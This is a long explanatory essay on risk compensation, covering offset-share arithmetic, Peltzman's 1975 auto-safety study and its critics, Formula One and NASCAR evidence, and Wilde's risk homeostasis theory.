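# Risk compensation and the defeat of safety devices by the people who operate them

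## Safety devices and the behavior they depend on

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to act more dangerously when they are, or feel, better protected. Researchers have studied it mostly on the road, where drivers choose their speed, their following distance and how closely they watch. But the idea applies to almost anything that shields people from harm, from the guard on a power press to a bicycle helmet. The practical question is how much of the injury reduction that engineers predict for a device remains once people have got used to it.

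In much of engineering, designers don't need to ask whether a safety improvement will change behavior. If a structural engineer doubles the safety factor of a steel beam (the ratio between the load that would break it and the load she expects on it), the beam is much further from failure, and the steel responds to load the same way as before. A driver, however, may drive differently because the manufacturer made the car safer. People can also use up the beam's spare strength by stacking more on the floor above it, but in that case the change is in what people do.

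Evans (1991) begins his survey of the subject in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* by quoting a 1938 passage by Gibson and Crooks. They wrote that a driver with better brakes soon learns the new stopping distance and then leaves the same relative margin as before, so the brakes alone make nobody safer. Smeed replied a decade after them that drivers would nearly always tend to adjust somewhat in this way, but he saw no reason why this should always cancel the gain exactly. Most of the later debate is about how much of the gain such adjustments cancel, and for which devices.

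### The terms

A *safety margin* is the distance a design leaves between normal operation and failure, such as the spare strength in a beam. On a road, the margin consists of time, distance and friction, and the designer does not set it alone. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), a literature review for a Belgian road-safety center, adopts an earlier distinction between the structural margin, such as the sight distance at a bend, and the behavioral margin, which is the room road users judge they have as they travel. A highway department can lengthen the sight distance, but drivers decide how much of the extra length to keep as a margin.

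An *interlock* takes some of that decision away by preventing a machine from running, or an operator from taking a step, until a safety condition is met. For example, an interlocked press will not cycle while its guard is open.

*Behavioral adaptation* is any change in people's behavior that follows a safety measure, whether it adds risk or removes it. The term was already in use in 1987, when an expert group began work on what became OECD's *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System*. Vrolix observes that writers on the subject mostly have the harmful changes in mind, which is a pity, because people adapt in the other direction as well. Sharp curves raise the accident rate, and yet roads with many of them are hardly more dangerous than straighter roads. Elvik (2022), in *Which is the more important for road safety*, estimates that drivers' own adjustments remove about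 70% of the extra risk that a curve would otherwise bring. (A curve is a hazard and not a safety measure, but this is the same process with the sign reversed.)

*Risk compensation* is behavioral adaptation that adds risk because people feel, or are, better protected. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn but risk compensation*, a study of the distance between people during the COVID-19 pandemic, describes it as one behavior that lowers the probability of harm leading to another that raises it. The two effects need not cancel out. The *Peltzman effect*, named after the economist Sam Peltzman, is the loss of some or all of a safety rule's expected benefit through risk compensation. *Risk homeostasis* is the psychologist Gerald Wilde's much stronger claim that people adjust their behavior until risk returns to a fixed target.

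Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" because it names an observation after one explanation of it. The objection seems fair, since someone who finds that people drive faster on new tires has measured their speed but not whether they feel protected.

The *engineering effect* of a device is the reduction in harm it would bring if nobody changed their behavior. Elvik (2002), in *To what extent can theory account for the findings of road safety*, models every road-safety measure as working through two causal chains, this one and a behavioral one, and Evans ties the two together in a line:

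actual change in safety = (1 + f) × engineering effect

Here f stands for feedback from users. The device delivers the full effect the engineers calculated when f = 0 and none of it when f = −1. The *offset share* is the percentage of the engineering effect that changed behavior cancels, or −f written as a percentage. If a rule should have cut deaths by 10% but cut them by only 6%, the offset share is 40%.

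When the offset share exceeds 100%, the device does net harm, and Evans thought there was at least one clear example. In a five-year study by Herms (1972), drivers hit 177 pedestrians in 400 painted crosswalks and 31 in 400 unpainted ones. More people walked in the painted crosswalks, but relative to their numbers, drivers still hit about twice as many of them there. Evans guessed that the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security that the behavior of approaching drivers did not justify. Nobody has a figure for the engineering effect of paint, so the offset share can't be calculated here, but the result was the opposite of what was intended.

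### Four responses that people confuse

The ordinary response is to spend the margin, and it need not break any rule. Hedlund, in a lecture on injury prevention, describes it as people "using up" the added safety through riskier actions. Evans reports two measurements that show what this looks like. Rumar and colleagues (1976) secretly timed Swedish drivers through a curve and found that those on studded tires went faster, though not by enough to use up all the extra grip. Evans and Herman (1976) put people in a stationary car at a crossing of two private roads and asked when they would still pull out in front of an oncoming car. With the engine at full performance instead of restricted, the drivers had 0.50 seconds more in hand, and they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. So they spent about three quarters of the gain and kept the rest. (Three quarters of a time margin is not an offset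 share of 75%, because nobody knows how many crashes the remaining 0.13 seconds prevents.)

People can also use up a safety margin by making trips they would not otherwise have made. *Behavioural adaptation and acceptance* lists taking the car instead of the train, driving on slippery roads, and driving as a novice. Margins can also shrink over decades without any one driver doing anything unusual. Elvik (2017) points out that bigger and faster vehicles have steadily reduced the margins that engineers built into roads.

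When drivers compensate by paying less attention, their speed and following distance may not change, so a roadside radar gun would record nothing unusual. Chen and Terken (2023) warn in *Driving Behaviour and Changing Behaviour* that drivers who use adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car in front, may come to rely on it so much that they respond more slowly to hazards. This becomes dangerous only when something happens that the system cannot handle and the driver has to notice it first.

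*Defeat* is making a safeguard ineffective on purpose, by removing it, bypassing it or feeding it a false signal. *Safety of machinery* (2007), an ISO amendment to the international standard on interlocks, cites research showing that operators often try this, and attributes it mainly to shortcomings in the design of the machine. An operator who tapes down a guard switch very likely feels less safe than before and does it because he wants the machine to run. Defeat is therefore usually not risk compensation, though it is behavioral adaptation because it follows a safety measure.

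The term *moral hazard* comes from insurance. Vrolix traces the concept in economics to Arrow (1963) and Pauly (1968). A person has less reason to prevent a loss if his insurer will pay for it and cannot watch how he behaves. Economists distinguish carelessness before an accident (ex ante moral hazard) from a greater readiness to file a claim after one (ex post), and only the carelessness adds accidents. Moral hazard differs from the other responses because insurance protects the driver's money but not his body. Since a policy has no engineering effect on injuries, no safety benefit offsets the harm from less careful driving.

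### The arithmetic of an offset

Expected harm is crash frequency multiplied by harm per crash. Suppose a device cuts harm per crash by a fraction e, and the people who have it then behave in a way that raises crash frequency by a fraction b. Harm becomes

(1 − e)(1 + b)

of what it was. The offset is complete when this product equals 1, which happens at b = e/(1 − e). For anything short of that, the offset share is b divided by this break-even value.

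For seat belts, e can be taken from the estimate by NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, that lap and shoulder belts reduce the risk of fatal injury to front-seat car occupants by 45%. The estimate dates from 1984 and compares belted occupants with those who wear no belt (Kahane 2000). The National Safety Council still publishes it alongside belt-use data for 2024. Whether belted drivers crash more often is a separate question, and the values of b below are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works.

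| Rise in crashes (b) | Harm to belted occupants | Offset share | Harm to people outside the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −45% | 0% | no change |
| 10% | −39.5% | 12% | +10% |
| 25% | −31% | 31% | +25% |
| 50% | −17.5% | 61% | +50% |
| 82% | no change | 100% | +82% |
| 100% | +10% | 122% | +100% |

With 10% more crashes, harm to occupants is 0.55 × 1.10 = 0.605 of its old level. It falls by 39.5% instead of the 45% the engineers promised, a loss of 5.5 points, or about 12% of the promised benefit. Belted drivers would have to crash about 82% more often to wipe out the benefit entirely. Weak devices are more of a concern because a smaller increase in crashes cancels their benefit. If a device cuts harm per crash by 10%, an 11% increase is enough, whereas if it cuts harm by 90%, drivers would have to crash ten times as often as before.

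The belt does nothing for pedestrians and cyclists, who are exposed to the 10% rise in crashes without any of the protection. The offset share therefore depends on whose harm is counted. Suppose people outside the car make up a fifth of all deaths to begin with. The belt's engineering effect is then a 36% reduction in total deaths, which the 10% rise in crashes cuts to just under 30%. The offset share is 18%, compared with 12% for occupants alone, and crashes would have to rise by 56% rather than 82% to cancel the benefit completely. An evaluation that counts only occupants will make the device look better than it is for everyone together.

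Faster driving makes crashes more severe as well as more frequent, and the two effects multiply. If a device that would otherwise cut occupants' harm by 45% leads to 10% more crashes, each 5% more harmful, harm falls by about 36.5% and the offset share rises to 19%. Defeating a device requires a different calculation, because it removes the device's protection without otherwise changing how dangerously people behave. If an interlock would cut injuries by 80% but operators bypass it for a quarter of the working time, injuries fall by 60%, an offset share of 25%. This assumes the bypassed hours are no more dangerous than the others. The loss is larger if operators bypass the interlock mainly for the riskiest jobs.

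### Why a change in behavior is not yet a failure

It follows that a study can show beyond doubt that people drive faster with some device, and leave open whether the device works. Evans goes further and says that the bare fact of a change is hardly worth reporting. It seems to him almost impossible that anything as visible and as widely discussed as a seat belt or a helmet would leave behavior exactly as it was, and he calls this "little more than a truism". What matters is the size of the change, and its sign. (For devices that users do not notice, such as the guard beams inside car doors, he knew of no case of a measurable response.)

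People who behave sensibly can also be expected to offset part of a device's safety benefit. Vrolix describes a model from Dulisse (1997) in which a driver values safety but also values other things, such as speed. If he gains safety without giving anything up, he will trade some of it for speed, much as someone who gets a pay rise will not save all of it. He then drives more riskily than if he had the device and kept his old habits, but he is probably still safer than he was without it, and his trips take less time. Chen and Terken give a similar example from road building. If dangerous curves are removed from a highway, drivers will speed up and some will crash as a result, but the highway may still have a lower accident risk than before.

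To call a device a failure, we need to know b in crashes, and we can't calculate that from higher speeds or shorter gaps unless we know how many crashes they cause. We also need to know who is in those crashes. The driver in Dulisse's model chose the trade-off and gains from it, but the cyclist beside him bears added risk without choosing it or benefiting from it.

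## Peltzman's theory of offsetting behavior and the dispute over his 1975 estimate

In 1975 Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, published *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* in the Journal of Political Economy. He argued that the safety equipment the US government had required in new cars since the 1960s had not reduced road deaths, partly because drivers had responded by driving more dangerously. The paper contains a theory of why drivers would do this and an estimate of how much they did, and the theory has held up much better than the estimate.

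### Driving intensity and its price

Peltzman assumed that drivers want "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and the like. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, adds rolling through stop signs, passing slower cars and talking on the phone. All of these save time or make the trip more pleasant, but they also cause crashes. Peltzman compared the driver to a worker choosing between leisure and income, who can have more of one only by giving up some of the other.

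Suppose that crashes are proportional to intensity, so that someone who drives with intensity y expects k × y crashes a year. Each crash costs him L, which covers repairs, injuries and the chance of being killed. His expected crash cost is then

k × L × y

For the driver, kL acts as the price of each extra unit of intensity, and he adds intensity until the next unit is worth no more to him than that. A device that halves L also halves this price, so some driving that was not worth the danger before is now worth it, and he drives faster. He crashes more often, but each crash does him less harm.

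The theory predicts the direction of the driver's response, but its size depends on how strongly his demand for intensity responds to its price. Economists measure this as an elasticity (roughly, the percentage by which people buy more when the price falls by 1%). His expected harm from crashes is price times quantity, like total spending on a good. If the elasticity is 0.25, halving the price raises crashes by 19%, but his expected harm still falls by about 40%. If it is 1, crashes double and his expected harm is the same as without the device. If it is 1.5, crashes almost triple and his expected harm is 41% higher than without the device, although he still prefers this outcome. The theory gives no reason to expect one of these elasticities over the others.

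David Henderson, an economist who took Peltzman's courses at UCLA, makes the same point in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. When something gets cheaper, we buy more of it, but not necessarily so much more that we spend more in total.

It is easy to build a complete offset into such a model by accident. In the LibreTexts textbook version, driving intensity I equals the car's safety level S multiplied by accident risk r, and the driver maximizes (1 − r) × I. This equals S × r × (1 − r), which is largest at r = 50% whatever S is. (The textbook uses unrealistically high risks to make the graph readable.) If S doubles, an engineer who assumes unchanged driving expects the risk to fall to 25%. Instead, the driver doubles his intensity and the risk stays at 50%, because doubling S doubles his satisfaction at every level of risk and so doesn't change which level is best. If the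 driver instead maximizes (1 − r) × I/(1 + I), so that enjoyment approaches a ceiling as intensity rises, doubling S cuts the risk from 41% to 37%. He then offsets 77% of the reduction that unchanged driving would have produced. The textbook acknowledges that the result depends on the formula, and concludes that only data can settle the size of the offset.

The theory also makes a prediction that can be used to test it. A driver responds mainly to the harm he himself would suffer in a crash, which a padded dashboard reduces without protecting the pedestrian he hits. If Peltzman was right, safety equipment should lead to more crashes, fewer occupant deaths per crash, and more deaths among people outside the car, whereas a device that didn't work would leave all three unchanged.

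### Do drivers think like this?

Leonard Evans, whose survey of user responses supplied the feedback formula used above, thought economists had misunderstood driving. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* he describes people who leave work by waiting for an elevator that is slower than the stairs, then amble to their cars. He found it implausible that these people, once behind the wheel, start weighing a few saved seconds against some added risk of death. He also mentions an August survey in Kuwait in which 30% of car occupants had no particular destination and were driving around to keep cool.

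The Kuwaiti evidence counts against models in which drivers care only about saving time, but not against Peltzman's, in which drivers also want thrills. Evans's objection is more damaging. He argues that people respond much more to how likely a bad outcome is than to how bad it would be, so a probable $20 fine does more to hold speeds down than the relationship between speed and the risk of dying. Most of the equipment Peltzman studied changes only what happens in a crash, and most drivers, on most days, do not expect to crash.

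Economists often answer doubts of this kind with the reverse example, a car made more dangerous. Armen Alchian of UCLA proposed mounting a spear on every steering wheel, pointing at the driver's heart, and predicted much less tailgating. Evans has a similar example, a car loaded with dynamite that would explode at the slightest impact, and he agrees that its owner would drive it very carefully. He thinks this is because the dynamite makes death a real possibility rather than a remote abstraction. The spear would no doubt reduce tailgating for the same reason, so it's a poor guide to how people respond to a padded dashboard.

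Henderson gives a more ordinary example from a family vacation. He was driving at 65 to 70 mph when his daughter, about seven, asked to unbuckle her seat belt to fetch a book from the back. He and his wife agreed, and he slowed to 55 and watched the road more closely until she was done. This is risk compensation in reverse, and many of his students recognized their own behavior in it. However, the Hendersons had just discussed the danger, while a driver who has worn a belt on every trip for ten years has no such reminder.

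Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, answer psychological objections in general by saying that it makes little difference whether drivers are perfectly rational or prone to bias, since either way they adjust to how safe their surroundings seem. That seems right, but it doesn't fully answer Evans, who doubts that a change in severity alone makes driving seem much safer to anyone. The theory therefore needs an estimate, which Peltzman provided.

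### How Peltzman arrived at zero

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made several safety features mandatory. Henderson names seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windshield, a padded instrument panel and a dual braking system, which can still partly brake the car if one circuit fails. Only the brakes help prevent crashes, while the other features reduce the harm when a crash happens.

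Engineering studies implied that the country would have had 20% more highway deaths each year without these devices, so the devices should have prevented one death in six. This estimate assumes that the devices did not change how people drove.

To check this, Peltzman needed to know how many people would have died if Congress had done nothing. Using data for 1947 to 1965, he fitted an equation that related the annual death rate to income, the cost of accidents, drinking, speed, the number of young people and a time trend. He then entered the values of these variables for 1966 through 1972 to project the death rate expected if the old relationships had continued. If the engineers were right, actual deaths should have dropped further below this projection as new cars replaced old ones. Peltzman found no such gap. The chapter on regulation in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) opens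 with the result he said he could put forward "most confidently", that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate".

He also looked at who was dying. According to the abstract, which LibreTexts reprints, the data over time implied that the rules had saved some occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents. The theory predicts this pattern, which is better evidence for offsetting behavior than the lack of a drop in deaths. But Peltzman notes in the abstract that the pattern did not appear in the cross-section data, which compare different places instead of different years. If drivers everywhere were responding to the same devices in the same way, it ought to appear in both.

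The offsets that Peltzman called "virtually complete" included more than the response of drivers, though readers have usually taken him to mean that drivers canceled the whole benefit. He criticized the engineering studies for ignoring both that response and what he called the nonregulatory demand for safety, meaning that people would have bought some safer cars without being forced to. If buyers would have paid for a third of the promised improvement anyway, the rules themselves could deliver only the other two thirds, and drivers would have needed to cancel only that much to bring the measured effect down to zero. The offset share, as defined earlier, covers driver behavior alone, so Peltzman's zero implies an offset share of 100% only if the market would have supplied nothing.

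Peltzman was more careful in a longer version for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published in December of the same year. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking" since regulation began. This is a much smaller claim than a virtually complete offset, and much easier to defend.

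Early readers who shared Peltzman's doubts about government received his study warmly, while road-safety researchers were less impressed. *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that forty professors of law and economics reviewed the study at a 1975 conference. By this account, they criticized only the general limits of econometrics and agreed that Peltzman's findings were the most reliable data available for making safety policy. The magazine also wrote that accidents and pedestrian injuries had "soared" above what could have been expected without the rules.

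### The critics

Hans Joksch, who had himself estimated the effects of safety devices in crashes, criticized Peltzman's equation in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976). He objected that Peltzman had chosen some of the variables arbitrarily, that some were correlated with each other, and that important factors were missing. When he reconstructed the time-series equations, he found them unstable and concluded that they were useless for prediction.

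This could happen because the years from 1947 to 1965 provide only nineteen data points for separating the effects of half a dozen variables. Several of these, such as income and speed, mostly rose together over the period, so many different combinations of coefficients will fit the past about equally well. Those combinations can give quite different projections once the variables stop moving together. A projection that is off by 15 or 20% after several years would be enough to hide the whole benefit the engineers had promised, or to show that benefit when there was none.

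Joksch also objected that the results for important factors differed between the time series and the cross-section, as we saw with pedestrians, and that Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers disagreed with their actual accident record. To illustrate how researchers can misuse trends, Joksch built a mock "model" of pedestrian deaths.

Leon Robertson, who studied injuries and their prevention, argued mainly that Peltzman had used the wrong death rates and the wrong stand-ins for things he couldn't measure (*A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, 1977). One example is the treatment of motorcycles. Under Peltzman's theory, drivers who feel protected inside the car cause more deaths outside it. But if more people take up motorcycling, more of them will die, even if car drivers become no more reckless. Counting these deaths together with those of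 pedestrians will therefore show an offset even when the only change is in what people ride.

Robertson changed the model to account for which vehicles were involved and dropped the proxy measures that he thought distorted it. This reversed the result. Regulation now appeared to have reduced deaths among car occupants substantially, with no effect on pedestrian deaths. He also cited other studies and found no evidence that people drove the regulated cars more riskily.

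That last comparison seems to me the most important part of the critique in principle, because it tests the theory where it should be easiest to confirm. The rules applied only to new cars, so for years protected and unprotected drivers shared the same roads, in the same weather, with the same price of gasoline. If the equipment makes people reckless, then the newer cars should be the ones hitting more pedestrians. National totals can't show this. (A comparison between cars has its own difficulty, since people who buy new cars may differ from people who drive old ones.)

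Robertson's revised equation is less decisive. It shows that Peltzman's conclusion depended on how he set up the model, which is damaging, but it uses the same few years of national data and so has much of the weakness that Joksch had found in the original. Peltzman published replies to Joksch in 1976 and to Robertson in 1977, and the argument over how to specify the model continued afterward.

Another approach is to look at the death rate itself, without equations. Evans, who rejected large offsets for seat belts, did this in a later book, whose text appears on his website, Science Serving Society. He saw no sign of a drop after the 1966 law that required federal safety standards for cars made in 1968 or later. The only notable dip came in 1974, when the oil embargo led to lower speeds. This is weak support for Peltzman, because a real effect could easily have been missed. According to Maheshri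 and Winston, the US fatality rate fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010. If safer cars took ten years to replace the old ones, a one-sixth reduction in deaths would add less than 2% a year to that decline, which is too little to see by eye in a series that varies so much from year to year.

The same problem affects a more recent argument in LibreTexts. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.17 in 2017, and the textbook says they should have fallen much more, given how much safer cars have become. That may be true, but to know how much more, we would need to estimate the effects of phones, traffic and everything else. Peltzman and his critics could not agree on the equivalent estimate for 1972.

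### Later American estimates

When other economists repeated the exercise, they mostly found that drivers responded, but not enough to cancel the benefit. Like Peltzman, Crandall and Graham (1984) used time-series evidence in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*. They found some offsetting behavior but concluded that the engineering effects of the devices "appear to swamp" it, which they noted differed substantially from Peltzman's original result. They also moved the discussion to the better question of how much offsetting occurs.

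Crandall and Graham's findings imply an offset share above zero and well below 100%. That range is wide, but it excludes Peltzman's famous claim of a complete offset. It is also consistent with an elasticity below 1 in the model above, where drivers choose more intensity when it becomes less risky but still face less expected harm.

Chirinko and Harper (1993) returned to national data nearly a decade later, and others went on to use state, county and city data. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering reviewed this literature before conducting their own study of airbags and antilock brakes, *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*. They report that most of the tests found evidence of offsetting behavior, that nearly all used aggregate data, and that most were by-products of studies designed to evaluate a particular policy.

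The majority of studies that found some offset makes it unlikely that drivers don't respond at all. But in that count, a study that finds a loss of 5% counts the same as one that finds a loss of 90%. Several of the studies also draw on overlapping years of the same American death statistics, so they aren't independent in the way that separate experiments would be.

Maheshri and Winston think that aggregate data can give credible causal answers only where a policy varies in a way that resembles an experiment, for example when some places adopt a rule and similar places do not. The federal standards of the 1960s applied to new cars across the whole country at once, which left no unregulated state for comparison. Even with more years of data, researchers could compare outcomes under the standards only with a projection from the past.

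### Racing drivers

Motor racing avoids many of these difficulties, so if risk compensation is real, it should show up there. A governing body changes the cars or the equipment, every driver gets the change at about the same time, and somebody records every accident. The drivers are few and well known, they are not drunk, and they know exactly what protection they have. There are also no pedestrians to count.

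*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, finds that drivers become more reckless as their cars become safer, other things being equal. It estimates that changes in safety from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, an offset share of about 100%. Peltzman had claimed that regulation made no net difference to deaths on ordinary highways in much the same period, but he attributed only part of that to drivers.

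When the study isolates changes in the chance of dying once an accident has happened, it finds that drivers respond more strongly. Evans had expected people to care about the likelihood of a crash and hardly at all about its severity, but Formula One drivers, at least, seem to care a good deal about severity.

Econlib quotes a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison that found a different result in NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, after it made a head-and-neck restraint compulsory. Accidents per race increased, as the theory predicts, but the restraint "almost completely eliminated serious driver injury". Drivers compensated, but the device was so effective that this barely affected their own safety. The two studies found a response in the same direction but differ greatly on how much of the benefit survived it. This suggests that the offset share depends heavily on the device, even among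 people who drive for a living.

It is less clear how this applies to commuters. Evans calculated that drivers in the Indianapolis 500 had died at 1,400 times the average driver's rate per mile. At the racing rate, over 30 million American drivers would die each year. He doubted that the same process could govern both racing and ordinary driving, and asked what other social relationship holds over such a wide range.

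The low risk of death in ordinary driving is one reason to share his doubt. For a racing driver of the 1960s, the chance of being killed was large enough to think about before every race, and a change in it was worth knowing about. In 2017, Americans drove about 85 million miles for each road death, a distance that would take someone who drives 12,000 miles a year about 7,000 years. The death rate was several times higher when Peltzman wrote, but still tiny next to that of racing. A device that halves a risk this small may not change how the car feels to drive.

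Racing drivers also gain much more from driving intensity than ordinary drivers do. A racer who brakes a little later than his rivals may win, and one who doesn't use added safety to go faster may lose to someone who does. An ordinary driver who passes three cars usually gains little, because they catch up at the next light. We should therefore expect racers to offset more of any safety gain than the public does. Racing shows that people can offset a device, even completely, when they know about it and have a strong reason to. For everyone else, the amount of offsetting in racing is closer to an upper bound than an estimate.

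### Peltzman's later account

In a 2016 interview, Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the estimate "a primitive piece of work" and said that if an undergraduate handed it in as a term paper nowadays, he would ask her to redo it. He thought its merit was that it gave a provocative answer to a well-posed question.

Peltzman also said that he had asked a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without seat belts, so that they could measure the benefit of the regulation. The assistant found no benefit, and when they looked further they found the response by drivers. This is a normal way to do research, but the search for an offset started from a projection that showed no benefit, and Joksch found that projection unstable. If the projection was wrong, there was less of a missing benefit for drivers' behavior to explain.

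His summary of the findings had also shifted a little. In the interview he said that the rules caused more accidents but less harmful ones, so the number of drivers killed was unchanged on balance. In the 1975 abstract he had reported that some occupants' lives were saved but more pedestrians were killed. Drivers offset all of their own added protection in the later account, whereas in the original they kept part of it and pedestrians were harmed.

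Peltzman said in the same interview that his critics accept the basic theory of an offsetting response and dispute only its size in specific cases. That is true of Crandall and Graham, but Robertson wrote that the evidence did not support the theory of driver behavior at all. The later evidence favors Peltzman on the theory, since most tests find some response, but Robertson and Joksch were right about his estimate.

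By then Peltzman had placed car safety in a broader argument about regulation. In a lecture published as Peltzman (2007), *Regulation and the Wealth of Nations*, he proposed that markets undermine regulation in two ways. People change their behavior in ways that work against a rule's purpose, and ordinary progress would have delivered much of the benefit anyway, "though more slowly and quietly". The second point is the nonregulatory demand for safety from his 1975 paper, which he now gave equal standing with drivers' responses. The long decline in the death rate before 1966 is at least consistent with it, but because that decline began with better roads and hospitals, it doesn't show how soon manufacturers would have fitted belts without regulation.

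According to Henderson, who attended the UCLA workshop where Peltzman first presented the study, Peltzman was asking only whether the legislation had achieved its aim, not doing a cost-benefit analysis. Henderson tried to press him on this, arguing that drivers who can drive more intensely gain something, such as time, that a count of deaths and injuries leaves out. A rule could therefore fail Peltzman's test and still leave drivers better off, while the pedestrians they hit were worse off.

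Peltzman also never advised anyone to leave a seat belt unfastened. He told Chicago Booth Review that people had taken him to be against seat belts, which he called "ridiculous". He still maintained that any rule will lead to some offsetting behavior, because regulation forbids people to do what they want without removing their reason for wanting it. This claim is much weaker than the one he made in 1975, since an offset share of 5% would be enough to support it.

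## Whether people hold risk at a constant level

Peltzman's theory leaves open how much of a device's benefit drivers will offset. Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, argued that in the long run they will offset all of it. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, Wilde (1982) claimed that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk that the population is willing to take. If he was right, better brakes and straighter roads cannot make a lasting difference to road deaths, and governments have spent much of their road-safety money on the wrong things.

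### The loop

Wilde calls the risk that people are willing to take their *target level*. Four things determine it: the expected benefits of risky behavior (such as time saved), its expected costs (such as a fine or a wrecked car), the expected benefits of safe behavior (such as an insurance discount) and its expected costs (such as an uncomfortable belt or a late arrival). The rest of the theory is a loop:

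1. A driver perceives a certain level of risk.
2. He compares it with his target.
3. If the perceived risk is below the target, he drives less carefully, and if it is above, he drives more carefully.
4. What all drivers do over a year produces that year's accident rate.
5. After some delay, people become aware of the accident rate, which changes the risk they perceive, and the loop starts again.

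The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this to a thermostat. With a sluggish heater, the temperature in a house swings up and down, but the average stays the same unless someone resets the dial. On this view, more skillful drivers and better roads are like a better heater, and the average level of risk changes only if people change the level they aim for.

Wilde meant this to apply well beyond driving. The same article describes a hypothetical cigarette that is half as deadly as an ordinary one. If worry about health is all that holds smokers back, they will smoke twice as much. Fewer of them will quit and more people will start, so deaths from smoking will rise. But people will then cut down on other unhealthy habits that they enjoy less, and the total death rate from lifestyle will stay about the same.

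John Adams, a geographer at University College London, popularized a similar loop under the name "risk thermostat". In his version, people weigh the rewards of taking risks against the danger they perceive, and each person's thermostat has its own setting. Adams was less interested than Wilde in showing that accident totals stay constant, because he thought they were a poor measure of danger. A road may have a good accident record because it has become so dangerous that parents no longer let their children cross it.

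### How the theory goes beyond risk compensation

Risk compensation requires only that people take more risk when they feel safer. Under risk homeostasis, they keep adjusting until they return to their target level of risk, so any device that doesn't change the target has a long-run offset share of 100%. The theory also implies that such a device can't cause lasting net harm, because people who found themselves above their target would become more careful.

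In Peltzman's model, safety equipment lowers the price of driving intensity, and Wilde's claim that people hold risk constant requires the elasticity of demand to be exactly 1. But the ILO Encyclopaedia defines the target as the level of risk at which people expect to get the most overall from their travel. A device that lets a driver go faster at the same risk may raise or lower that level, and would leave it unchanged only by coincidence. So even drivers who always aim for the level that is best for them won't necessarily return to the old one.

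The full argument needs four premises:

- People perceive the risk they run and notice when it changes.
- They have a target level of risk, which safety devices do not alter.
- They adjust their behavior until the perceived risk matches the target.
- If they have misjudged the risk, the accident rate corrects them.

### Noticing a change in a rare risk

Suppose that a driver crashes once every ten years on average and that a new device cuts this rate by a fifth. In a century of driving he would expect eight crashes instead of ten. Because crashes come at irregular intervals, it would take him about a thousand years to be reasonably sure, from his own record, that anything had changed. A group of a hundred drivers who pooled their records could do it in ten years, but by then their cars and roads would have changed too. (For deaths, the numbers are far worse.)

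Drivers can notice other things, such as how quickly the car stops or how often they skid. If a device changes these, they don't need statistics to respond to it. A stronger windshield gives them no such signal. O'Neill and Williams draw this distinction in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, a rebuttal of Wilde. They worked at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. They accept that better brakes or headlights may lead people to drive faster, but see no reason to expect this from equipment that does not affect the task of driving and that many drivers don't know they have.

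Wilde's theory allows for mistakes, as long as people do not consistently over- or underestimate the risk. Some probably do. According to *Assessing Willingness to Engage in Risky Driving Behaviour Using Naturalistic Driving Footage*, young drivers who take risks without a crash or a penalty may wrongly learn that their driving is acceptable. Most people's risky driving usually ends well, so they will tend to conclude from experience that it is safer than it is.

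A steady bias in how people perceive risk would not refute the theory, since a thermostat that always reads two degrees too low still keeps the house at a constant temperature. It would be a bigger problem for the theory if people did not notice a change in risk at all. That seems to be true of most equipment that works only in a crash, unless people learn of the change from news of the accident rate.

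### The unit of the target

A constant level of risk has to be constant per something. For road traffic, the ILO article gives the accident rate per hour that people spend on the road, but elsewhere it also uses the annual rate per head of population. In his later exchange with O'Neill and Williams, Wilde called the rate per head "the most relevant". The measures are connected:

deaths per person = deaths per mile × miles per person

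deaths per hour = deaths per mile × average speed

O'Neill and Williams quote Wilde's figures for the United States between 1927 and 1987. Deaths per kilometer fell by a factor of about nine, while deaths per head showed no clear trend, so distance driven per person must have risen about ninefold. For deaths per hour of driving to have stayed constant, average speeds would also have had to rise ninefold, for example from 20 mph to 180 mph. Wilde could avoid this conclusion by counting all the hours that people spend on the road, including on foot, because Americans walked more in 1927. But a rate that includes walking no longer describes a driver who compares the risk he perceives in his car with the risk he will accept there.

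Leonard Evans made a broader argument against the hourly rate in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*. Deaths per mile were more than 800% higher on some American rural roads than on urban Interstates, and more than 900% higher nationwide in 1921 than in 1988. No plausible conversion from miles to hours could remove differences this large. The comparison between roads is weaker evidence against Wilde than the comparison between years, because he claims only that average risk over time is constant, and a driver could be above his target on one road and below it on another.

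It is also unclear whose target level of risk is supposed to stay constant. *Behavioural and Analytical Considerations in Transport Safety policy* notes an inconsistency in Peltzman's account, because if safer cars make drivers more reckless, pedestrians should respond by taking more care. This is a bigger problem for Wilde, because in his theory pedestrians have a target too. If regulation did shift deaths from drivers to pedestrians, as Peltzman found, pedestrians did not hold their own risk constant.

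### The long fall in road deaths

The usual evidence against homeostasis is that travel has become far safer. Evans's figures on Science Serving Society show that American deaths per mile traveled fell by 94% between 1921 and 2002. Wilde did not dispute the trend but denied that distance was the right unit. He argued that we count suicides per head of population, and that nobody would measure success in preventing them by suicides per kilometer of rope sold. If safer roads lead people to travel more, so that just as many die each year, the country has gained mobility but not safety.

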